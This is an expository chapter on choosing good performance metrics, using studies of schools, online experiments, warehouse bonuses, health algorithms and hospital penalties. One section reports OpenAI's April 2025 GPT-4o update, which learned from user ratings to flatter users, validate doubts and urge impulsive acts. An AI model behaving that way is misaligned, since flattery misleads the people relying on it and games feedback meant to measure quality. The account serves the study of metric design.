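A metric that tracks the goal is no use if nobody can afford the data or if they arrive too late to act on. Designers can usefully assess cost, availability and immediacy together, because the same data tend to do well on all three. A website's logs already exist, cost almost nothing to read and are ready the same day. To learn whether this month's visitors are still customers in three years, the company has to track them for that long. A designer who looks for cheap, available and quick data will therefore usually measure something that happens early.

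### What better data are worth

Existing data are sometimes good enough. Manheim notes that hospitals' administrative records can be as useful as clinical data for understanding risk, and that a company can often find a website's faults from its logs without surveying users. But Manheim warns that things that are easy to measure are rarely the important ones.

Baker's model gives a rough guide to how much to spend on better data. In the earlier invented example with two tasks, a metric that counted only the first task produced a surplus of 4.5, and one that added up both produced 12.25. If data on the first task are free, it is worth paying up to the difference, 7.75, for data on the second. In general, the designer should weigh the loss from doing without better data against their price and the time they take from the people being measured. Every extra school test, for example, takes up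 a lesson.

### Leading and lagging measures

A *lagging* measure records the outcome itself, or something close to it, after it has happened. A *leading* measure changes earlier and serves as a proxy for the lagging one. For a self-driving car, the number of crashes is a lagging measure, and the number of times it brakes hard could be a leading one. Manheim, who takes the distinction from the RAND report on automated vehicles, says that lagging measures may come too late but can be more precise and more causally connected to the goal. Leading measures typically have no clear causal relationship with the goal.

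The same metric can be a leading indicator for one goal and a lagging indicator for another. An end-of-year test score is a lagging measure of how well a pupil learned the syllabus and a leading measure of the pupil's earnings at forty. The designer therefore has to say which outcome a metric is meant to predict, and how long that outcome takes to appear, before calling the metric timely.

### Why fast feedback motivates people

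Levitt, List and colleagues (2016), in *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, tested the effect of delaying rewards on more than 5,700 pupils in three school districts in and around Chicago. The pupils took short computer-based tests that they had little reason to care about. Just before a test, the examiner offered some groups a reward for beating their previous score. Nobody had time to study, so any improvement had to come from greater effort during the test.

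Over five rounds of the experiment, $20 in cash paid right after the test raised scores by 0.07 to 0.15 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to about five months of learning. An offer of $10 had little or no effect in two of the three districts. In the autumn 2010 round, the researchers also told some pupils that the reward would come a month later. In the "loss" versions, pupils received the reward before the test and had to give it back if they didn't improve. The table shows the effects in the autumn 2010 round in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

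| Reward | Handed over at once | Handed over a month later |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.09 (0.06) | −0.03 (0.10) |
| Trophy worth about $3 | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| $20, loss version | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.18 (0.12) |
| Trophy, loss version | 0.27 (0.07) | −0.05 (0.10) |

None of the delayed rewards had a statistically significant effect, and as a group they did significantly worse than the immediate ones. Ordinary impatience could explain this only if pupils discounted the future at more than 800% a year. The individual comparisons are weaker, however. The gap for the plain $20 reward is only about one standard error, and the largest gap comes from the loss version of the trophy. The delayed groups were also small, with 44 to 168 pupils each. In the next round, that winter, even immediate rewards had almost no effect, and Levitt and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. The experiments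 make it likely that a month's delay weakens a reward for schoolchildren, but they don't show that it removes the effect entirely or that adults would react the same way.

The experiments also show a danger of fast rewards. In under an hour, scores rose by the equivalent of five months' learning, though the pupils presumably learned very little in that time. A school that used the scores to judge its teaching would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

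### When early numbers point the wrong way

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more useful relative to the results. Two of the top long-term goals of Bing's executives were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success by those measures.

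Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and queries per session can change. More sessions per user is a good sign, because satisfied users come back. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, although fewer can mean that users gave up.

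Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 lifts the monthly total from 20 to 22. If the user later gets frustrated and cuts back to 8 sessions, the total drops to 17.6, lower than before the bug. A two-week experiment might detect only the rise. Kohavi and colleagues give no figures for the long-term loss, but infer it by comparing the bug to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to its competitors.

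Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. Sessions per user can be calculated from the same logs as the query count, on the same day and at the same cost, so Bing could adopt a better metric without waiting longer for results. If a quick metric fails vetting, its designer should look for another that is just as quick before accepting a slower one.

Google did measure a long-term effect, in a study of how people learn to ignore ads. An extra ad on a results page may earn money today, but people who see too many poor ads become less willing to click on any. This change in habits takes months and is small compared with the direct effect of showing more ads, which itself varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they separated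 the two:

1. For about three months, they show one group of users the usual ads and another group a changed version, such as a page with more ads. Each user stays in the same group throughout.
2. They then show both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicking must now come from what the users learned during those months.
3. To follow the learning while it happens, they also draw a fresh group of users each day and show them the changed version for that day only. The fresh group and the long-exposed group see the same kind of page, so a difference between them reflects past exposure.

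In ten such studies, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads. Google's staff used these results to build a formula that uses ad quality to predict the long-term effect of a change, so they no longer had to wait three months for every decision. In 2011 Google altered its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They are describing their own employer's success, but they acknowledge that the formula rests on very few studies, some of them of similar changes, and doesn't cover changes to the design of the page.

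The long-term penalty for showing ads may be much smaller at companies other than Google. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of the ads increased the time they spent on the platform by only 6%. Time on a platform and willingness to click on ads are different outcomes, so this doesn't contradict Google's result, but it suggests that a company should measure the long-term effect on its own users rather than use another company's figure.

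### Building a proxy from several early measures

Medical researchers have long used *surrogates*, early outcomes that stand in for later ones, such as tumour size for survival in cancer trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of the later one. A government could use this method to estimate whether smaller classes lead more pupils to finish high school, without waiting ten years to find out.

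1. It assigns pupils at random to small or ordinary classes and records their maths and reading scores a year later.
2. It finds a second dataset, perhaps on older pupils, with the same two scores and a record of who graduated. This dataset doesn't need to include class size.
3. In the second dataset, it fits a formula that predicts graduation from the two scores. The prediction is the surrogate index.
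4. It applies the formula to every pupil in the experiment and compares the average prediction for small classes with the average for ordinary ones.

If each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.4-percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6-percentage-point higher chance, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. These weights come from the data, so nobody has to argue about which score matters more. If small classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the predicted effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 percentage points.

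Besides random assignment, the method depends on two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that once we know a pupil's scores and background, class size doesn't help predict whether the pupil will graduate. *Comparability* means that pupils with the same scores and background have the same chance of graduating in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of employment records. They set aside the long-term results of the 5,445 people in the Riverside trial and built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme's true effect at Riverside was to raise the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two early estimates of this effect.

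| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| First 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so an evaluator who assumed the early gains would last would have estimated the effect at nearly twice its true size. The index came close to the true effect after a year and a half, but after a single quarter it was less accurate than the simple average.

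To test surrogacy, Athey and colleagues checked whether taking part in the programme still predicted later employment after they accounted for the early outcomes. With three or fewer quarters of data, participation was still a strong predictor, so surrogacy failed. They could run this test only because they had the long-term results. Someone who needs the index doesn't have those results yet, and Athey and colleagues prove that the method's assumptions then have no testable implications.

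### How the assumptions fail

The early measures may not capture the whole effect. For example, smaller classes might raise earnings by improving social skills that maths and reading tests don't measure, and the index would then leave out part of the benefit.

A new treatment may also raise an early measure in a way not seen in the old data. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on ads to predict purchases. If its past ads were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people who aren't, so the index wrongly predicts more sales. They suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, and note that using several tests can similarly reduce teaching to the test.

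Hidden common causes, such as the keenness that leads students to attend class, are harder to deal with. If people who like a streaming service both watch more of it and renew, a feature that keeps people watching without making them like the service more will seem better than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even if the change affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. In the worst case, engagement rises while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

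Comparability can fail through the passage of time alone. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of subscriber discounts, assumes that a given level of reading and early revenue implies the same long-term retention in the old data as in the new. This assumption would probably fail if a cheaper rival had appeared in between.

A designer who plans to attach rewards to an index should worry most about the clickbait problem, because the reward is a new treatment. If a government paid training providers according to the six-quarter employment index, the providers could push people into any job likely to last eighteen months. Early employment might then predict employment nine years later much less well than it did in the Californian data.

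### Learning from past experiments

An index that predicts long-term results in one study may not do so in the next, so Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) proposes calculating the index's error in each of many trials and measuring how much the errors vary. This is more useful for vetting a proxy than a single correlation because it shows how wrong the proxy is likely to be about the next intervention.

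Companies that run many experiments can use past ones to predict the long-term effects of new ones. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 past experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company, to predict a change's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days. Their method treats each past result as one data point that pairs its early effects with its eventual effect. For a new experiment, it finds the past results with the most similar early effects and fits a line through them to make the prediction. This avoids the surrogacy assumption, which Hartog and colleagues think often fails online because users remain exposed to a change after the early period ends. The method also relies on differences between treated and untreated users, which were much steadier at DoorDash than the underlying levels. Hartog and colleagues report better predictions than those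 from comparable versions of the surrogate index.

The method needs many completed experiments, which a school district or a small firm won't have. Its "long term" is 55 days, much shorter than nine years. It also assumes that the new experiment resembles the old ones, which an organisation tying pay to a metric for the first time can't rely on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into many of these problems with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next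 day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

At this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These data already existed, cost very little and arrived within seconds. They were also informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and says that other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, may have contributed. The episode therefore doesn't show how much damage the thumbs signal did by itself.

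Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tested the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluation and user-test results over the expert testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

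The user test was a weaker check than it seemed, because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If training had taught the model to win approval with flattery, this would have counted as an improvement. A *held-out measure*, a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for, might have revealed the problem. The testers' impressions came closest to one, but they were subjective and hard to quantify.

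OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That measure is slower and probably better. But a user who enjoys flattery could remain satisfied for months while acting on bad advice, so OpenAI would also need to measure whether the advice was good.

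## Simplicity and trust

A metric that uses good, timely data can still fail because participants can't tell which behaviour raises it (a failure of *simplicity*), or because they or the administrators suspect someone of manipulating it (a failure of *trust*). The designer has to check for each separately, since a metric can have one quality without the other. Most people trust their bathroom scales without knowing how they work, and a salesperson may understand a commission but still suspect the manager of crediting sales to friends.

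### Bonuses that people misunderstand

The Teacher Incentive Fund, a US federal programme, helped pay for teachers' bonuses in high-need schools. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Impact Evaluation of the Teacher Incentive Fund* describes a trial in ten districts, where researchers randomly assigned schools to offer either performance bonuses or a flat 1% bonus for everyone. In the second year, performance bonuses averaged $1,760, and the largest in a typical district was nearly $7,000. Yet Mathematica, which ran the evaluation, found that 38% of eligible teachers still didn't understand that they could earn one, down from 51% a year earlier.

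*Evaluation of the Teacher Incentive Fund* (Speroni, Burkander and Wellington, 2017) found that teachers typically thought the maximum bonus was about 40% of its true size. The bonuses raised reading and maths results by 1 to 2 percentile points, or about four weeks of learning. Better-informed teachers might have responded more strongly, but the trial can't show whether they would have, because it varied the bonus and not how it was explained.

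*The Role of Communication of Performance Schemes* (Englmaier, Roider and Sunde, 2014) reports an experiment that varied how a European lettuce farm explained its piece rates. Each manager led a harvest team of more than thirty people and earned a piece rate. The firm set a new rate for each team and shift, and managers could learn it before they started work. For one month, the firm also briefed randomly chosen teams on the rate and posted it on their harvesting machines. Output rose by 3.3–3.8%, largely because managers moved more workers to cutting. Quality fell by 2.4–5.4%, although this could be due to chance.

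Englmaier and colleagues think the notice drew managers' attention to an incentive they already knew about. If so, a metric can lose some of its effect even when everyone could explain it correctly. A reminder about one reward may also draw attention away from work it doesn't mention.

### A catch that few workers noticed

Complexity can also hide from workers a reason to do less. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, studied a warehouse where workers collect goods for online orders. The firm divided each worker's speed by a target rate and based a bonus on the result. The bonus raised effort by about 12.5%. The firm then considered updating the targets from workers' own recent speed. This creates what economists call a *ratchet effect*, where working fast now makes the next target harder.

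Suppose the target and the average speed at the site are both 100 scans an hour. A worker who does 110 for three weeks scores 1.10. The next target is the average of the worker's speed and the site's, or 105, so the same speed now scores 1.05. If the worker had kept to 100 at first, the target would have stayed at 100, and a later speed of 110 would have scored 1.10. The worker therefore loses about half the reward for the early effort.

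The firm tried this rule on about half of 1,294 new workers, chosen at random. Those workers slowed down by 0.1% compared with the others, which is indistinguishable from zero. A model that Abeler and colleagues had fitted to workers' response to the original bonus predicted that anyone who fully understood the new rule would slow down by at least 5.5%. A second trial lasted ten months, giving workers more time to learn, but the slowdown was still only about 1%.

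The model could be wrong about what a well-informed worker would do, since some may have feared dismissal for being slow. The researchers therefore ran an online version with the firm's workers, in which nobody's job was at risk. Workers had 90 seconds to click a button as often as possible. In periods when it made sense to hold back, those under a complex rule like the warehouse's averaged 440 clicks, while those under a simpler rule, which subtracted one period's earnings from the next period's, averaged 337. When asked for the best strategy, 19% of workers under the complex rule mentioned a reason to slow down, compared with 44% under the simple one.

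A further experiment added the complications one at a time, with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the last column, 0 means people worked as if the catch didn't exist, and 1 means they slowed down as much as they should according to the model.

| Rule | Mentioned the reason to hold back | Size of response |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings now reduce earnings later | 80% | 0.98 |
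| The same, with a small random change to the target | 71% | 0.85 |
| As above, but effort now raises the later target | 58% | 0.26 |
| As above, but explained in units of output instead of money | 40% | 0.13 |

The response fell sharply between the second and third rows, although most people still mentioned the reason to hold back. They probably knew that working fast had a downside but not how large it was.

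### A comprehension test

A designer can look for such misunderstandings before adopting a metric.

1. Write six to ten sample cases, including ordinary ones, some close to any cut-off, and at least one in which behaviour now affects a later score.
2. Show the rule to about twenty of the people it would cover, in the words they would see at work.
3. Ask each of them, working alone, to predict the score in every case, and then to say what they would do to earn the most.
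4. Count the errors in each case and check whether people made the same mistake.

For the warehouse rule, one test case could be a worker who does 110 scans an hour throughout. The correct scores are 1.10 and then 1.05, and anyone who answers 1.10 twice has overlooked the moving target. If people give different wrong answers, that would suggest the wording is unclear, whereas the same wrong answer from many people would suggest that the rule has an effect that is easy to miss.

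Twenty people are enough to find common mistakes. If one person in five misunderstands a rule, a random group of twenty will include at least one such person 99% of the time, compared with 89% for a group of ten. But a group of twenty is too small to measure precisely how common a mistake is. If four of them make it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

The people who take the test should resemble those the metric will cover. In the warehouse experiments, workers who did better on a short test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were more likely to notice the catch, so a trial run among the firm's analysts could make the rule look clearer than it is. Administrators should take the test too, because some of the warehouse's managers apparently hadn't realised that the new rule could slow people down. A readability score can't replace the test, because people understood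 the simple online rule better than the complex one even though its instructions were longer and harder to read.

Abeler and colleagues found that workers who recognised the catch online had also slowed down more in the ten-month warehouse trial, which suggests that people's understanding of a rule is related to how they behave under it. They didn't use a test like this to vet a metric, though.

### When confusion helps the designer

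Confusion may have weakened the teachers' bonuses, but it helped the warehouse firm. Workers understood that speed earned a bonus but missed the part of the rule that they could have exploited by slowing down. Abeler and colleagues estimate that the firm's profits and the combined benefit to the firm and its workers were both higher than they would have been if everyone had understood. But under the existing rule, workers put in more effort than was in their interest, at a cost to each of at least 6% of an average weekly bonus. The researchers conclude that a firm should plainly state the parts of a rule that encourage effort and limit complexity to the parts that discourage it.

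That seems risky advice for someone choosing a metric. In the researchers' model, clearing up the last bit of confusion can change behaviour sharply, so years of good results might end soon after one worker explains the catch to the rest. Workers may also resent a firm that profited from their mistake. If a comprehension test reveals a catch, it is usually safer to remove it, for example by basing new targets on a different group's speed. (Keeping a metric secret on purpose involves other trade-offs.)

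### The Houston teachers' case

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers using software that neither they nor the district could inspect. The software, owned by a company called SAS, compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's pupils with the state average. The district defined effectiveness by these "value-added" scores and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In 2014, the teachers' union and several teachers sued.

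According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, teachers received a general account of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching that the district credited to them. They didn't get the source code and algorithms, which SAS treated as trade secrets, or most of the test data, including the results of the pupils used for comparison. The district never checked the scores it bought. An expert witness for the teachers couldn't reproduce them, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district told teachers that recalculating a single score after correcting an error would require it to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

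The district asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. In May 2017, the court refused to do so for the claim that the district had violated teachers' right to due process by giving them "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of scores that could lead to their dismissal. The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers, dismissed for drug use, successfully challenged the decision because the laboratory had not kept the urine samples for them to retest.

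The teachers lost their other claims. The court held that a government may rationally use a blunt tool, and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. It also held that the policy wasn't unconstitutionally vague, since teachers knew that a low score could lead to dismissal. It said the remedy for a secret algorithm was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

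The district settled the case in October 2017 without a trial and, according to the American Federation of Teachers, agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, 2017). It had ended its contract with SAS before the settlement. Education Week (2017) counted the suit among more than a dozen that teachers' unions had filed around the country at about the same time.

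The ruling is a narrow legal precedent because it came from a single trial-level court and concerned public employees with a constitutional right not to lose their jobs unfairly, which a private company's staff generally don't have. Any employer could still use the court's reasoning as a practical check. Before a metric is adopted, its designer gives an outsider one participant's data and the documentation, and asks them to calculate the score. If the outsider can't reproduce it, participants won't be able to tell whether a low score reflects a clerical error or a bad year.

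Publishing the code would have made the scores easier to trust, but probably not simpler. According to the National Education Policy Center, the teachers also argued that the scores were incomprehensible and therefore very hard to use to improve their teaching.

### Composite scores and their weights

Houston combined the value-added score with ratings of a teacher's instruction and professional conduct. A *composite score* like this is a weighted sum of its components. Student results counted for 50% of the appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and for 30% in 2014–15.

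An example with two invented teachers, rated out of 5, shows what such a change can do. Teacher A has a 4 for student results and a 2 for each of the other two components. Teacher B has a 2 for student results and a 3.5 for each of the other two.

| Weight on student results | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Houston, 2012–14) | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| 45% | 2.90 | 2.83 |
| 40% | 2.80 | 2.90 |
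| 30% (Houston, 2014–15) | 2.60 | 3.05 |

Teacher A leads the other teacher by 2 points on student results and trails by 1.5 on everything else, so they tie when student results have a weight of 1.5 / (2 + 1.5), or about 43%. Lowering that weight from 45% to 40% therefore reverses their ranking, although neither has taught any differently. A designer can recalculate the full ranking with each weight moved up or down by five percentage points and count how many people cross the line for a bonus or a dismissal. If many do, somebody should be able to explain how the goal justifies the chosen weights.

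Even a user who knows the weights may misjudge how much each component matters, because that also depends on how widely the ratings vary. Suppose instruction has a weight of 50%, but its ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.4 because observers give nearly everyone a 3 or a 4. If student results have a weight of 30% and a standard deviation of 1.2, their weighted standard deviation is 0.36, compared with 0.20 for instruction, so they affect the ranking more.

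The Houston teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors align their instruction ratings with the value-added scores. The district denied it, and the court left the question open. If every supervisor had done so in 2014–15, when instruction counted for 50% of the appraisal, the secret score would in effect have determined 80% of it.

### Simple metrics for complicated work

Simple formulas suit only simple work. Pay per windscreen succeeded because the job was narrow, but teaching and programming have many parts, and any formula that covers them all will be hard to follow. Manheim suggests pairing numbers with human judgement, such as programmers' ratings of each other's work, which wouldn't reward fast but sloppy code. But the ratings take up working time, people may flatter their raters, and colleagues may undermine each other if they compete for the same bonus.

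People can also use a simple metric to choose what to investigate, then make the decision themselves. A school might use low test growth as a reason to send two experienced teachers to watch some lessons. Teachers could understand the number, and nobody would lose a job over it alone. Each observer should record their ratings before seeing the test results or the other's ratings. Otherwise they may adjust their ratings to match the number, as the Houston teachers said their supervisors had to do.

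## Fairness

Manheim warns that an unfair metric may achieve its narrow purpose but undermine social trust in the longer term. He also thinks public authorities have to meet a higher standard of fairness than private firms.

### Three questions about fairness

Suppose a delivery firm pays a $200 weekly bonus to every courier who delivers at least 500 parcels. Manheim's fairness criterion raises three questions about this scheme, and the answers can differ.

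- **Is the reward proportionate to what people contribute to the goal?** A courier who delivers 499 parcels gets nothing, although the firm gains almost as much from that courier as from one who delivers 500. Paying 40 cents a parcel would solve this.
- **Do some groups gain for reasons unrelated to the goal?** Couriers who serve blocks of flats can deliver more parcels an hour than equally hard-working couriers in the countryside. Paying by the parcel doesn't help with this, but separate targets for each kind of route might.
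- **Do costs fall on people outside the scheme?** Couriers in a hurry may park in cycle lanes and endanger cyclists, who have no say in the bonus.

(People may also object to a rule because it involves chance or because administrators chose it afterwards, whoever gains from it.)

A metric may track the goal well on average and still be inaccurate for part of the population, so an unfair advantage for one group can be hard to see.

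### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who most need the help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients.

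The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict their medical costs for the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

Cost was used as a proxy for need, and it passed the usual check because patients with the same score later had about the same costs, whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

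The researchers then compared the number of chronic conditions, which the software did not predict, in patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia showed the same pattern. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

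Black patients with a given number of chronic conditions cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and mistrust and discrimination in health care.

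To show the size of the gap, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No software could match this exactly, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which software would have to predict.

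To test what a developer could do in practice, they also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the quantity they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Quantity predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
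| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The selected group accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness, which fit the programme's purpose better.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the predicted quantity to an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

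Doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random from patients with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect proxy too. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. Extra nursing also may not help the sickest patients most.

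### Simpson's paradox

A metric that compares organisations can be unfair when they serve different mixes of people. In the earlier comparison of two schools, the better school had the lower overall pass rate, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

| | Advantaged pupils who pass | Disadvantaged pupils who pass | All pupils who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
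| School B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

School B has a higher pass rate than School A among both advantaged and disadvantaged pupils, but its overall pass rate is 15 points lower. If each school had equal numbers of advantaged and disadvantaged pupils, 70% would pass at School A and 77.5% at School B. School A's more advantaged intake therefore gives it a 22.5-point lead, which School B's better results reduce by 7.5 points to 15.

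If a government paid schools by their overall pass rate, School B might find it easier to raise its rate by changing its intake than by improving its teaching. By exchanging 43 of its disadvantaged pupils for 43 of School A's advantaged ones, it could raise its pass rate to 82%, while School A's would drop to about 65%. If each group's pass rate at each school stayed the same, about two fewer pupils would pass in total, because the exchange would lower the pass rate of the disadvantaged pupils who moved by more than it raised that of the advantaged pupils.

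Manheim recommends publishing separate results for each group because this prevents the reversal. But results for small groups are noisy. If one more of School B's 20 advantaged pupils failed, its lead in that group would vanish, and chance could explain a single year's lead in either group. After five years of the same results, its combined lead would be hard to attribute to chance.

The choice of groups also matters. Grouping pupils by family income makes sense because schools can't control it. Grouping them by whether they are in the top class would not make sense, because a school could raise both groups' averages by moving its weakest top-class pupils down, as long as they still scored higher than the pupils they joined.

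### The dispute over hospital readmissions

Reporting results separately for each group doesn't settle how much to pay an organisation that serves disadvantaged people. The usual solution is *risk adjustment*, which compares each organisation's results with those expected for the people it serves. The designer has to decide which of these people's circumstances to include, and American hospitals and officials have argued for years about whether to include poverty.

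Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program cuts payments to hospitals by up to 3% if too many patients return within 30 days of going home. In 2014 it fined 2,610 hospitals a total of $428 million, according to Barnett, Hsu and McWilliams (2015), in *Patient Characteristics and Differences in Hospital Readmission Rates*. For each of several conditions, such as heart failure and pneumonia, Medicare calculates

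excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions.

A hospital's ratio is its predicted number of readmissions, which reflects its own record, divided by the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients. A hospital with 22 predicted readmissions and 20 expected ones has a ratio of 1.10. The expected number accounts for patients' age, sex and diagnoses, but not their income. At first, any ratio above 1 counted towards a penalty.

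Barnett and colleagues tested whether this adjustment was sufficient. They linked Medicare records to a national survey that added 29 patient characteristics, including education, wealth and difficulty with daily tasks. With Medicare's adjustments alone, readmission rates differed by 4.41 percentage points between the fifth of hospitals with the highest rates and the fifth with the lowest. Adjusting for the additional characteristics reduced the difference by 48%, to 2.29 points. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.67 to 3.33 points, so these characteristics could explain between about 15% and 76% of the original difference.

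Hospitals that serve poor patients have a reasonable complaint about Medicare's readmission penalties. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* reports that the penalties cover unplanned returns that have nothing to do with the original stay. The fines take money from hospitals whose patients need the most help and give every hospital a reason to avoid such patients.

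If Medicare adjusts hospitals' readmission rates for patients' poverty, it may excuse poor care, since some hospitals that serve many poor patients may provide worse care. *Social Risk Factors and Performance Under Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Programs*, a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services, found evidence that both poverty and worse care contribute to readmissions. Poorer patients were more likely to be readmitted than other patients at the same hospital, but hospitals that served many poor patients also differed in ways the data didn't explain.

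The National Academies' *Accounting for Social Risk Factors in Medicare Payment* (2017) proposes adjusting only for the difference between poor and other patients at the same hospital, which separates the effect of poverty from differences between hospitals. In an invented example, 10% of Hospital X's patients are poor, and the readmission rate is 18% for them and 15% for everyone else. At Hospital Y, 70% are poor, and the rates are 20% and 17%. Poverty adds 3 points at both hospitals, which the adjustment removes. Hospital Y's rates are also 2 points higher than Hospital X's for both groups, and the adjustment leaves that difference in place.

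| Method | How much worse Hospital Y looks |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.8 points |
| Adjust for the 3-point difference within each hospital | 2.0 points |
| Adjust for the 4.25-point difference across all patients | 1.25 points |
| Compare Hospital Y only with hospitals identical to it | 0 points |

An unadjusted comparison counts the effect of patients' poverty against Hospital Y. Across all patients, the difference between poor patients and others is larger than 3 points because most poor patients go to the worse hospital. Adjusting for this larger difference therefore hides some of the bad care, and comparing Hospital Y only with identical hospitals hides all of it.

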